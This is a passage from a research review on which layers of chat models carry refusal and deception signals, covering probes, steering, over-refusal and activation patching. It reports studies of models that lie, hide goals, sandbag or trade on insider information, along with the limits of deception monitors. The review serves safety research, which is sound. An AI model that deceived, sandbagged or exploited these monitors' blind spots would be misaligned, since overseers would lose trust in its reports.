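Chat models refuse most malicious prompts and answer most normal ones. A gap between malicious and normal prompts at the last prompt token could therefore mean that the model has detected harm, that it is about to refuse, or both. Zhao and colleagues raise this question about the clusters that previous researchers found at that token. Their experiments, described earlier, linked harmfulness to the last instruction token and refusal to the last prompt token.

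Separating harm recognition from refusal requires prompts such as harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The cosine curves come from pairs labelled only as normal or malicious, so they cannot be used to separate the two. The scaling step does use harmless requests that the model refuses, which seems to favour refusal as the explanation. But a model may refuse to explain how to kill a process because it misclassifies the request as harmful, and scaling could be amplifying that error.

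Steering gives no clearer results than reading does. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post asked what happens when the appended question about harm is reversed, and the researchers replied that the results are mixed. The steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer, and sometimes still answers something like "No".

Most searches for refusal directions cover only the template tokens. *COSMIC* (2025) computes candidate directions at every layer for the last five tokens of the template, which gives 160 candidates in a 32-layer model. The rationale is that these tokens hold less of the request's content. This approach is well suited to finding refusal, but it skips the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness.

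Joad and colleagues also used template tokens, and they note that harmfulness may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the instruction. Their settings for Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. They ablated a layer-12 direction taken from the end-of-turn marker, the first token after the instruction, and steered with a layer-16 direction taken from three tokens later. But this is only one model, and in Qwen-7B-Chat they used layer 14 and the last token for both operations.

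*HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal signals before the model starts its reply. A layer profile built from plainly worded harmful requests may therefore look quite different from one built from disguised harmful requests.

### Over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether over-refusal uses the same direction as justified refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five tasks, such as translating a text or judging its sentiment, and varied the text from bland to openly harmful. For example, translating a question about making chlorine gas is a legitimate task with alarming content. They used GPT-4o to label the replies as answers or refusals, and analysed activations at the final token.

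To find a direction for justified refusals, they took the difference between the mean activations for harmful requests the model refused and benign requests it answered. They projected every activation onto this direction and measured the gap between the two groups' average projections. The gap peaked at layers 11 and 17 of 32. Ablating the direction from layer 11 reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent.

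The over-refused prompts did not form a group of their own. They stayed among the other prompts for the same task, with translations near translations and sentiment questions near sentiment questions. Maskey and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

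(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 means they are not separated. Grouping the prompts by task gave the highest average score, 0.45, at layer 12. A point with this score is about 55 per cent as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other one. Grouping the prompts within each task by whether the model refused gave a score of at most 0.17, in a later layer.

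At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the justified-refusal direction, so about 17 per cent (0.41²) of its squared length lay along that direction. This overlap explains why removing the justified-refusal direction also reduced over-refusal, but by less than it reduced justified refusal. Over-refused prompts also needed more principal components to account for 80 per cent of their variance. Steering separately for each task eliminated over-refusal with less damage to justified refusals.

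Layer 11 or 17 is thus a reasonable answer for where justified refusal becomes visible in this model, but it may be a poor guide to over-refusal. This complicates Li and colleagues' procedure, which sets the edges of their band by counting over-refusals. Their prompts were plain questions with a dangerous-sounding verb, which may behave more like harmful requests than translation tasks do. Still, the band that maximises over-refusal need not be the one that produces justified refusals.

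Maskey and colleagues also trained probes at every layer. The probe that identified the task was 80 per cent accurate at layer 1 and 99 per cent accurate by layer 6, because each task has its own instruction wording. The probe that separated over-refused prompts from answered ones improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. A third probe, which separated over-refusals from justified refusals, was almost perfect from layer 1. The researchers warn that this may reflect differences in wording, because the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets.

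### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline requests they cannot fulfil, such as one for the phone number of someone who does not exist. These refusals can help distinguish a layer that responds to refusal in general from one that responds to danger, because only the first should respond to them.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built a dataset of 213 sets of four prompts to test this. The prompts in each set share a topic and have similar wording. One asks about something fictional or unknowable, and another asks for something private or dangerous. The other two are controls, which make a small edit to each of these prompts so that it becomes answerable. The researchers kept a set only if all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,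 Gemma-2-9B-it and a version of each with extra refusal training.

At each layer, averaging the difference between refused prompts and their controls at the last token gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The cosine between the two directions rose through the early layers, peaked at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.50, and remained high afterwards. The peak was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model.

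The researchers also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them, which sounds like much stronger agreement. The figure follows directly from the cosine. For two unit vectors with cosine c, the projection onto the midline is

√((1 + c) / 2)

With c = 0.70 this is 0.92, and with c = 0.79 it is 0.95. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71, so the cosine is more informative.

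Joad and colleagues found less agreement across eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, at layer 20 of 42, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Their categories differed in subject and style as well as in the reason for refusing, whereas Son and colleagues matched subject and style. With the safety direction ablated, the model still refused 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts in the non-safety categories, so a single direction does not account for every kind of refusal.

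Probes that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals. This asymmetry was present from the early layers onwards.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and only later represents the reason. Their main evidence for the second stage comes from a direction specific to knowledge refusals, which they defined at the last layer. When they projected the activation differences from every layer onto this direction, the projections for the two kinds of refusal stayed close to zero for most of the network and separated sharply near the end.

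That finding may only mean that the late layers put into words a reason for refusal that was already present in another form. A model presumably has to detect that a name is unknown or that a request is dangerous before it can refuse for that reason, so information about the reason should exist early on, and the early asymmetry between the probes suggests that it does. The directions found at the last layer fit this reading, since they promote words such as "legal" and "privacy" for safety refusals and "presently" for knowledge refusals.

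Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, and the researchers did not rescale the differences to a common length before projecting them, so some of the late separation could come from that growth. They repeated the analysis with directions defined at other layers and again found the largest separation late in the network, but the growth would affect those results too.

### Refusal during a chain of thought

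In a reasoning model, the decision whether to refuse can depend on tokens the model generates after the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues located this decision within the chain of thought. They chose prompts that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, but for which any given chain almost always led to the same result. They then cut the chain after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each cut.

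On 32 such prompts, the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was often settled after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it became predictable more gradually over the whole chain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, which may be why its chains influence the decision for longer. The models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show that training is the cause. The prompts are also unusual because the researchers selected ones where the chain decided the outcome.

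Yamaguchi and colleagues found refusal directions by averaging activations over either the last tokens of the prompt or the whole chain, and they chose a layer separately for each model and type of direction. A direction averaged over the whole chain cannot show when the decision occurred. Locating refusal therefore requires identifying a position in the chain as well as a layer, because the relevant layer could differ between the start of the chain and the end.

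### The conflicting estimates

The table lists the layers that researchers have linked to refusal in ordinary chat models. It includes the CKA result for Llama-2-7B-Chat for comparison, although that experiment was not about refusal.

| Model | Method | Layers named | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Cosine gap and weight scaling | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 | Li and colleagues |
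| Llama-2-7B-chat | Cosine gap and weight scaling | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma-2b-it | Cosine gap and weight scaling | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 | Li and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | Cosine gap and weight scaling | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Largest changes in CKA, ordinary prompts | 8–14 | 0.25–0.44 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score gap along the refusal direction | 11 and 17 | 0.34 and 0.53 | Maskey and colleagues |
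| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probe for over-refusal against justified refusal | From 1 | From 0.03 | Maskey and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Agreement between safety and knowledge refusals | Varies | 0.25–0.50 | Son and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Signal specific to knowledge refusals | Final layers | Near 1 | Son and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Direction chosen for ablation; for steering | 12; 16 | 0.38; 0.50 | Joad and colleagues |
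| Gemma-2-9B | Direction chosen for steering | 20 | 0.48 | Joad and colleagues |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Direction chosen for ablation and steering | 14 | 0.44 | Joad and colleagues |
| Llama-2 70B | Direction whose ablation best suppressed refusal | 21 | 0.26 | Arditi and colleagues |
| Qwen 72B | Direction whose ablation best suppressed refusal | 62 | 0.78 | Arditi and colleagues |

Differences between models cannot explain all of the variation in these estimates. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same architecture, yet the estimates for them range from layer 1 to the final layers. Maskey and colleagues obtained layers 1, 11 and 17 from a single model, and their circuit analysis suggests that the attention heads behind refusal are spread across late layers.

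Token position explains some of the disagreement, but probably only a small part. Li et al., Maskey et al. and Son et al. all used the final token and still identified different layers. The choice of position affects what an analyst finds more than the layer where they find it, since the last instruction token and the last template token seem to hold different information.

The choice of what to measure matters much more. Suppose a signal for refusal first appears at layer 8, grows by the same amount at every layer up to layer 14, and then stays constant. Analysts could all describe this process correctly and still name different layers. One looking for the point where harmful and harmless prompts diverge will name layer 8, one looking for the fastest change will name layers 8 to 14, and one looking for the largest gap might name any layer from 14 to the end, depending on small random differences.

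Activations in many models share a large common component, which can also distort the measurement by pushing every cosine towards 1. In Llama-3-8B, Son and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.898 between the two refused prompts in each set and 0.938 between the two controls. In Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 0.983 and 0.988. The gap in angle is nearly 6° in Llama and less than 2° in Qwen. Both models refused and answered the same prompts, so Qwen's smaller gap does not mean that it distinguishes them less well. If the common component changes with depth, the cosine gap can widen or narrow at some layer without any change in the signal. Subtracting each layer's average activation before computing the cosines would largely avoid this.

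### Harmless prompts close to the boundary

The choice of harmless prompts affects how well layers seem to separate them from harmful ones, and how early that separation seems to appear. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, for example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of classifier on last-token activations from every layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the training data from 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary instructions, after removing any that the models were likely to over-refuse.

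The classifiers were highly accurate across the layers. When the researchers applied them to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke over-refusal, the classifiers labelled these much as they had labelled the malicious prompts. In Llama3-8B, however, the logit lens showed words such as "sure" and "glad" for ordinary prompts, "sorry" and "unfortunately" for malicious ones, and a mixture of the two kinds for the OR-Bench prompts.

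The classifier results do not establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models cannot effectively distinguish over-refused prompts from malicious ones. The classifiers' training data contained no difficult harmless prompts, so they could succeed in training by detecting dangerous vocabulary or the style of one dataset. A classifier trained on both malicious and OR-Bench prompts might find a different direction that separates them.

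This also helps reconcile the paper with that of Maskey and colleagues, who found over-refused prompts close to benign ones. Their prompts embedded dangerous words in a task such as translation, and the task dominated the geometry, so the nearest neighbours of an over-refused prompt are likely to be other prompts for the same task. OR-Bench prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so their nearest neighbours are likely to be harmful questions on the same subject.

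Matched prompts give a better idea of what a layer can separate. At the layer where the two refusal directions agreed most, Son and colleagues' probes separated safety refusals from their controls with 82 to 86 per cent accuracy, and knowledge refusals from theirs with about 95 per cent. Yet the researchers had kept only prompts for which the models' behaviour perfectly separated both kinds of refusal from their controls. Either the last-token activations at that layer do not yet fully contain the decision, or 213 pairs are too few for a linear probe to find it among thousands of dimensions. Probes in *The Entanglement Wall* also did much worse on closely matched prompts than on a broad comparison.

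A simple model shows why easy prompts make layers look interchangeable. Assume that a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless prompts, and let d be the gap between the two groups, measured as Cohen's d. If the threshold lets through all but 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts it catches is

Φ(d − 2.33)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

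| Gap d | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

If d is 3 at layer 10 and 4 at layer 14, the AUROC profile is almost flat, even though at a 1 per cent false-positive rate a monitor at layer 10 would miss a quarter of the harmful prompts and one at layer 14 only a twentieth. A profile of d itself, or of the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, would show the difference. Low false-positive rates matter in practice because, if one request in a thousand is harmful, even a 1 per cent rate produces about ten false alarms for every harmful request.

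Suppose some harmless prompts lie halfway between the ordinary ones and the harmful ones. At layer 14, their gap from the harmful prompts is 2, and AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.92. With the original threshold, the monitor flags 37 per cent of these harmless prompts. Raising the threshold until it flags only 1 per cent of them would reduce the share of harmful prompts caught from 95 to 37 per cent.

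Difficult prompts can also change which layer looks best. An early layer that detects dangerous words will separate a bomb recipe from a cake recipe well, but fail on a question about disposing of fireworks safely. A later layer that represents the user's intent might perform about equally on both. Only the difficult prompts would show that the later layer adds something.

### How much of "middle layers" holds up

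Nearly all the estimates for models with 2 to 9 billion parameters fall between relative depths of 0.2 and 0.6, excluding the first-layer and final-layer results, which probably reflect the wording of prompts and replies. This gives the original claim some support, because the researchers used different methods, prompts and model families. But a layer chosen at random would fall in that range about 40 per cent of the time. "Early to middle" would be a more accurate description, since most of the estimates are at or before the halfway point.

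The evidence is much weaker for larger models. The two estimates from Arditi and colleagues are far apart, and their search selected one direction per model from many that may have worked almost as well. The middle of the network may still matter in reasoning models, but researchers would have to show this separately for different points in the chain of thought.

There is less evidence that these layers are devoted to safety than that refusal develops in them. The same layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat also change a great deal on prompts unrelated to safety, and in other models they carry much of what safety refusals share with refusals for lack of knowledge. The results better fit the narrower claim that, in small chat models, the early and middle layers turn the content of a request into a decision about how to respond, including whether to refuse. To show that some of these layers are specific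 to safety, researchers would need to compare models with and without refusal training, using matched prompts and measuring at both the last instruction token and the last template token.

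## Where deception becomes visible in the layers

Refusals usually begin with a few recognisable words, so an analyst knows which activations to examine. Deception has no standard opening and can occur anywhere in a long reply, as a denial, an invented detail or an omission. The same sentence can also be a lie from one model and honest from another. Most researchers have therefore studied something easier to label, such as false statements or instructions to lie, and the layers they identify may reflect these more than deception.

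### Labels that depend on belief

In one experiment from *Telling FIBS*, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given the goal to only one of them, so only that model was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same form, but a probe trained on other kinds of falsehood still distinguished the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

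A model trained to say something false does not necessarily believe the opposite. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. For their own 13 models, they kept only replies where the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. One model, trained to assume that its user was female, used feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Selecting replies by their written reasoning favours lies that show up there, which may be easier to detect than others.

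An instruction to lie is not a reliable label either, because models do not always obey it. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told seven models to judge factual statements either truthfully or incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, the instruction to be incorrect lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent, but Mistral-7B's only from 96 to 92 per cent. Labelling replies by instruction would count the correct answers Mistral gave under that instruction as lies.

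### Arguments for wrong answers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) told language models which answer to defend, right or wrong, on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and US foreign policy. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Another language model checked whether each argument was persuasive and kept to the assigned answer. It classified 66.5 per cent of responses from the smallest Qwen model as deceptive, and 79.2 per cent from the largest.

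The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, using the activation at the last token. Accuracy was close to 50 per cent in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and declined slightly after that. Even at the peak, probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter models did little better than chance. The larger Qwen models reached 70 to 80 per cent, and the larger DeepSeek model exceeded 90 per cent.

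The labels record which answer a model had to defend. A small model may not know that the answer is wrong, in which case there is no deception for the probe to find. In a larger model, the probe may detect a false conclusion or a weak argument, with no intention to mislead behind it. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. One could test this by showing a model the same arguments and attributing them to someone else. If the same layers separated the two kinds of argument equally well, the probe would be detecting something about the arguments themselves.

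### Twenty to a hundred directions

Boxo and colleagues also asked how many directions carry this information. They trained a probe, removed its direction from every activation, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This procedure, called iterative null-space projection, took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

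The number of rounds depends on the variation around the signal as well as on the signal, so a count of 100 does not mean that a model has 100 separate representations of deception. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the classes differed by 10 along a noisy coordinate and by 1 along a precise one, and a probe could rely almost entirely on the second. Removing that probe's direction leaves the first coordinate, where the classes still differ by one standard deviation, so a second probe also succeeds. Yet the class averages differ along only one direction, (10, 1), and removing it would have made every linear probe fail at once.

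We also can't infer from the count how many layers are involved, because the procedure works on activations from one layer at a time. A single layer could contain all 100 directions, or many layers could carry the same one forward. But the result does show that one probe's direction doesn't contain all of a layer's information about these labels. So if an analyst removes that direction at the "deception layer" and the model keeps deceiving, the layer may still be the right one.

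### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. In each example, an instruction tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, is then placed in the model's reply. A linear classifier learns to identify which instruction the model received from the activations at one layer. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

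Despite this simple training, the probe worked in more realistic scenarios, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where models concealed insider trading or sandbagged. The original paper reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the probe classifies whole replies by their average score. With the threshold set on whole replies, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

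The same training worked much less well on Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets and only 0.518 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each dataset separately scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. They may have scored higher partly by learning quirks of each dataset, but the activations evidently contained information that the original probe did not use.

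Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar gap at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on sandbagging reached 0.869. When they used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 principal components, but still trained the probe on role-play, its AUROC rose to 0.832. Judging the layer by the first probe alone would therefore underestimate how much information it holds about sandbagging.

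Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to measure how much the choice of layer matters. In Gemma, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, and the layer explained only 2.7 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 5.8 per cent. The researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42. The result suggests that layers between the middle and about three-quarters of the way through are nearly interchangeable for detecting deception, but it does not cover the early layers.

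### When truth and obedience share a label

Long and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, whether the instruction was truthful, neutral or deceptive. These peaks don't establish where deception happens, because a model that obeys an instruction to answer incorrectly always gives the opposite of the true answer. A probe trained under that instruction could therefore succeed by detecting either the truth or the planned answer.

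Jayabahu (2026) examines this ambiguity in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally. It should give a rival the opposite value.

| Who asks | True bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to detect the truth, the prescribed answer or a mixture, and we couldn't tell which from its training data. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the truth has an AUROC of exactly 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

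Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the output letter. A probe trained only on conversations with allies identified the true bit perfectly in rival conversations at some earlier layers, but its AUROC began to fall around the middle of the network and ended at 0.006. Probes trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 to the last layer, so the later layers still contained the true bit.

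The comparison shows that the true bit was still available in the final layer, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed training set was also about twice as large. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of lies, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying.

The prompt states the bit, so the model does not work out the truth at layer 4, and the probe there may be reading a copy. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Mixed probes on a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24 of 42. This is better evidence of a middle-layer computation, but the model is computing the truth there rather than deception. None of the models tested on this version deceived rivals reliably.

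Layer profiles are especially prone to this problem because analysts train a new probe at every layer. The probe at layer 10 may follow the truth and the one at layer 30 the prescribed answer, even if both are available at every layer. Jayabahu found such a switch between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but their AUROCs for the truth on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

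A similar confusion might explain the worst result in Natarajan and colleagues' study, an AUROC of 0.374 on questions that models could answer correctly but were under pressure to lie about. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admitted a problem with the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the admission as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

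### Lying without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed lies with lies that Llama-3.1-70B told under temptation. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and knows that reporting an injury will bring heavy fines. Someone then asks whether the injury happened. A second language model labelled the replies as honest or deceptive.

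The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on honest and on deceptive examples, at five of the model's 80 layers. "Prompt" means the last prompt token and "reply" means the tokens of the response.

| Trained on | Tested on | Layer 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, reply | Spontaneous, reply | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Spontaneous, reply | Instructed, reply | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
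| Instructed, prompt | Spontaneous, reply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spontaneous, prompt | Spontaneous, prompt | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The first row gives no reason to prefer any of these layers. In the third row, layer 35 is where the overlap between instructed and spontaneous lying becomes visible, rather than deception itself. For invented facts, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of lying was 0.52 there.

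The last row suggests that the model's activations at the end of the prompt do not yet encode whether it will lie, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can detect. In ordinary chat models, by contrast, analysts can usually predict refusal at the last prompt token. The high scores in the replies also need to be compared with those of a text-only classifier, because replies that deny the injury use different words from replies that admit it.

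Another approach is to look for features that already have a label such as "deception". Sparse autoencoders break each activation into a few features from a large dictionary, and a language model can label each feature from the text that activates it. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *The Secret Agenda* with a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few games.

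In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" mostly stayed inactive when the model lied. Only one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it lying, although the same tool could stop it mentioning bananas. The labels may be poor. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) used steering and circuit analysis to find features in Qwen3-4B that did shift its answers between deceptive and honest.

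DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features on 149 prompts about insider trading. In two-dimensional plots of the feature activations, replies that carried out the trade formed separate clusters from refusals. However, making an illegal trade is not in itself deceptive, and the features that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation and trading code. The clusters may therefore reflect whether the model traded or refused, rather than whether it was deceptive. Both experiments studied features and did not compare layers.

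Deception has no fixed form, but researchers can partly overcome this by asking the model about its own conduct. *Telling FIBS* adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each action, inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and compares the probe's scores for the two answers. The probes combine six layers spread from 30 to 90 per cent of the network's depth. The best probe detected agents working on a hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, though these agents had instructions to pursue it.

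Lies that come from training are harder to detect. A single-layer probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.91 on instructed lies, but only 0.75 on the models Cooney and colleagues trained. The multi-layer probes in *Telling FIBS* scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight such models, but only 0.63 on one that sandbagged in mathematics. The last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the sandbagging, so the model may not have represented its own tendency to sandbag until then.

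### How much of this is about deception

| Model | What the labels record | Layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek, 1.5B–14B | Whether the model argued for a wrong answer | Peak | About 0.67 | Boxo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The answer, "True" or "False" | 14 | 0.44 | Long and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B | The answer, "True" or "False" | 21 | 0.50 | Long and colleagues |
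| Gemma-2-9B | A secret bit stated in the prompt | From 4 | From 0.10 | Jayabahu |
| Gemma-2-9B | A secret bit the model must infer | By 24 | By 0.57 | Jayabahu |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Whether a tempted model's reply was deceptive | 20–40, all similar | 0.25–0.50 | Luikham |

Except for the result on the bit stated in the prompt, every result in the table that identifies a particular layer places it between relative depths of 0.44 and 0.67. This is reasonable evidence that small models compute whether a statement is true, and which answer to give, around the middle of the network or slightly later. But the labels in all of these results concern truth or an assigned answer. Luikham's labels come closest to strategic deception, and their profile is flat across the layers tested.

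Even Luikham's scenarios do not show that the model lied because of what the listener would come to believe. The pair of identical denials in *Telling FIBS* is a better starting point for a layer profile because only the belief differs between them. Researchers would still need to vary whether the lie could benefit the model, as Shkolnikov proposed, to separate strategic deception from a trained habit of denial.

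## Whether the layer that reveals a behaviour also controls it

A developer who wants to change how a model behaves often trains a probe at every layer and steers at the layer where the probe scores highest. This assumes that the best layer for reading a behaviour is also the best layer for changing it. A layer profile can't confirm this assumption because it describes unaltered activations. To test it, a developer can intervene at many layers, measure the behaviour each time, and compare the resulting curve with the curve of probe scores. The two curves match closely in some models and hardly at all in others.

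### Interventions and their controls

In a steering sweep, the analyst computes a direction at each layer, adds it at that layer alone, and records how the model's replies change. Activations usually grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes a smaller relative change in later layers. To correct for this, one can scale the vector to the activation:

h → h + α‖h‖v

where v has length 1. With α = 0.12, an activation of length 50 receives a push of length 6, and one of length 200 receives a push of length 24.

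Adding any vector of that size might disturb the model, so the analyst repeats the sweep with random vectors of the same length. If these cause as many refusals as the refusal direction does, the layer is merely sensitive to disturbance.

A random direction is a weak control for ablation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, about 0.02 per cent, so removing it changes almost nothing. The direction under test may hold much more, and removing it could do damage for that reason alone. A stricter, energy-matched control removes other directions that carry as much of the activation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, which studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They removed the direction that separates text from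 images in the first eight layers, then gave the model text-only problems. Accuracy fell by 15.2 percentage points more on spatial problems than on logic problems. With energy-matched directions, the difference was −1.9 points. For ablating a set of features, the corresponding control is a random set of the same size.

Activation patching works in two directions. Suppose a model refuses request A and answers a similar request B. If copying an activation from A's run into B's makes the model refuse B, that activation is sufficient to produce a refusal in B's run. If copying the corresponding activation from B's run into A's stops the refusal, the activation it replaced was necessary for refusing A.

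*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses a small circuit that recognises the phrase "Nobel Peace" to show how the two tests can give different results. The circuit needs both words, an attention head in one layer, and a neuron in the next. Corrupting any of these parts breaks the circuit, so the necessity test finds them all. The sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because restoring the neuron's output alone repairs the result, while restoring an earlier part alone does not.

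### Why success at a layer does not show where the computation began

Suppose a model recognises a harmful request at the last instruction token in layer 8. Attention copies the result to the last prompt token in layer 12, and layer 20 turns it into a refusal. Patching the last prompt token will work at every layer from 12 onwards but fail at layer 8, so an analyst who patches only that token will miss the layer where the model recognised the harm. At the end of the network, patching the last prompt token always copies the first output token too, because the first output token depends only on the final vector at that position.

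*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore describes a successful patch as evidence that the patched component is a sufficient "control handle" for the behaviour. Patching other components might work equally well, and the model might produce the behaviour without this one.

An intervention can even work by a route the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a toy network of three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but the output adds twice its value. The third copies the input, and the output adds its value once. An input of 1 gives the units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

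Patching the first run with the second only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), because the runs differ by 4/√2 along that direction. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch transfers the answer, but it does so by activating the second unit, which is inactive for every real input. Copying both of the first two units in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, which shows that their real values do not transfer the answer.

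The same thing can happen in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case where patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer did not reduce it.

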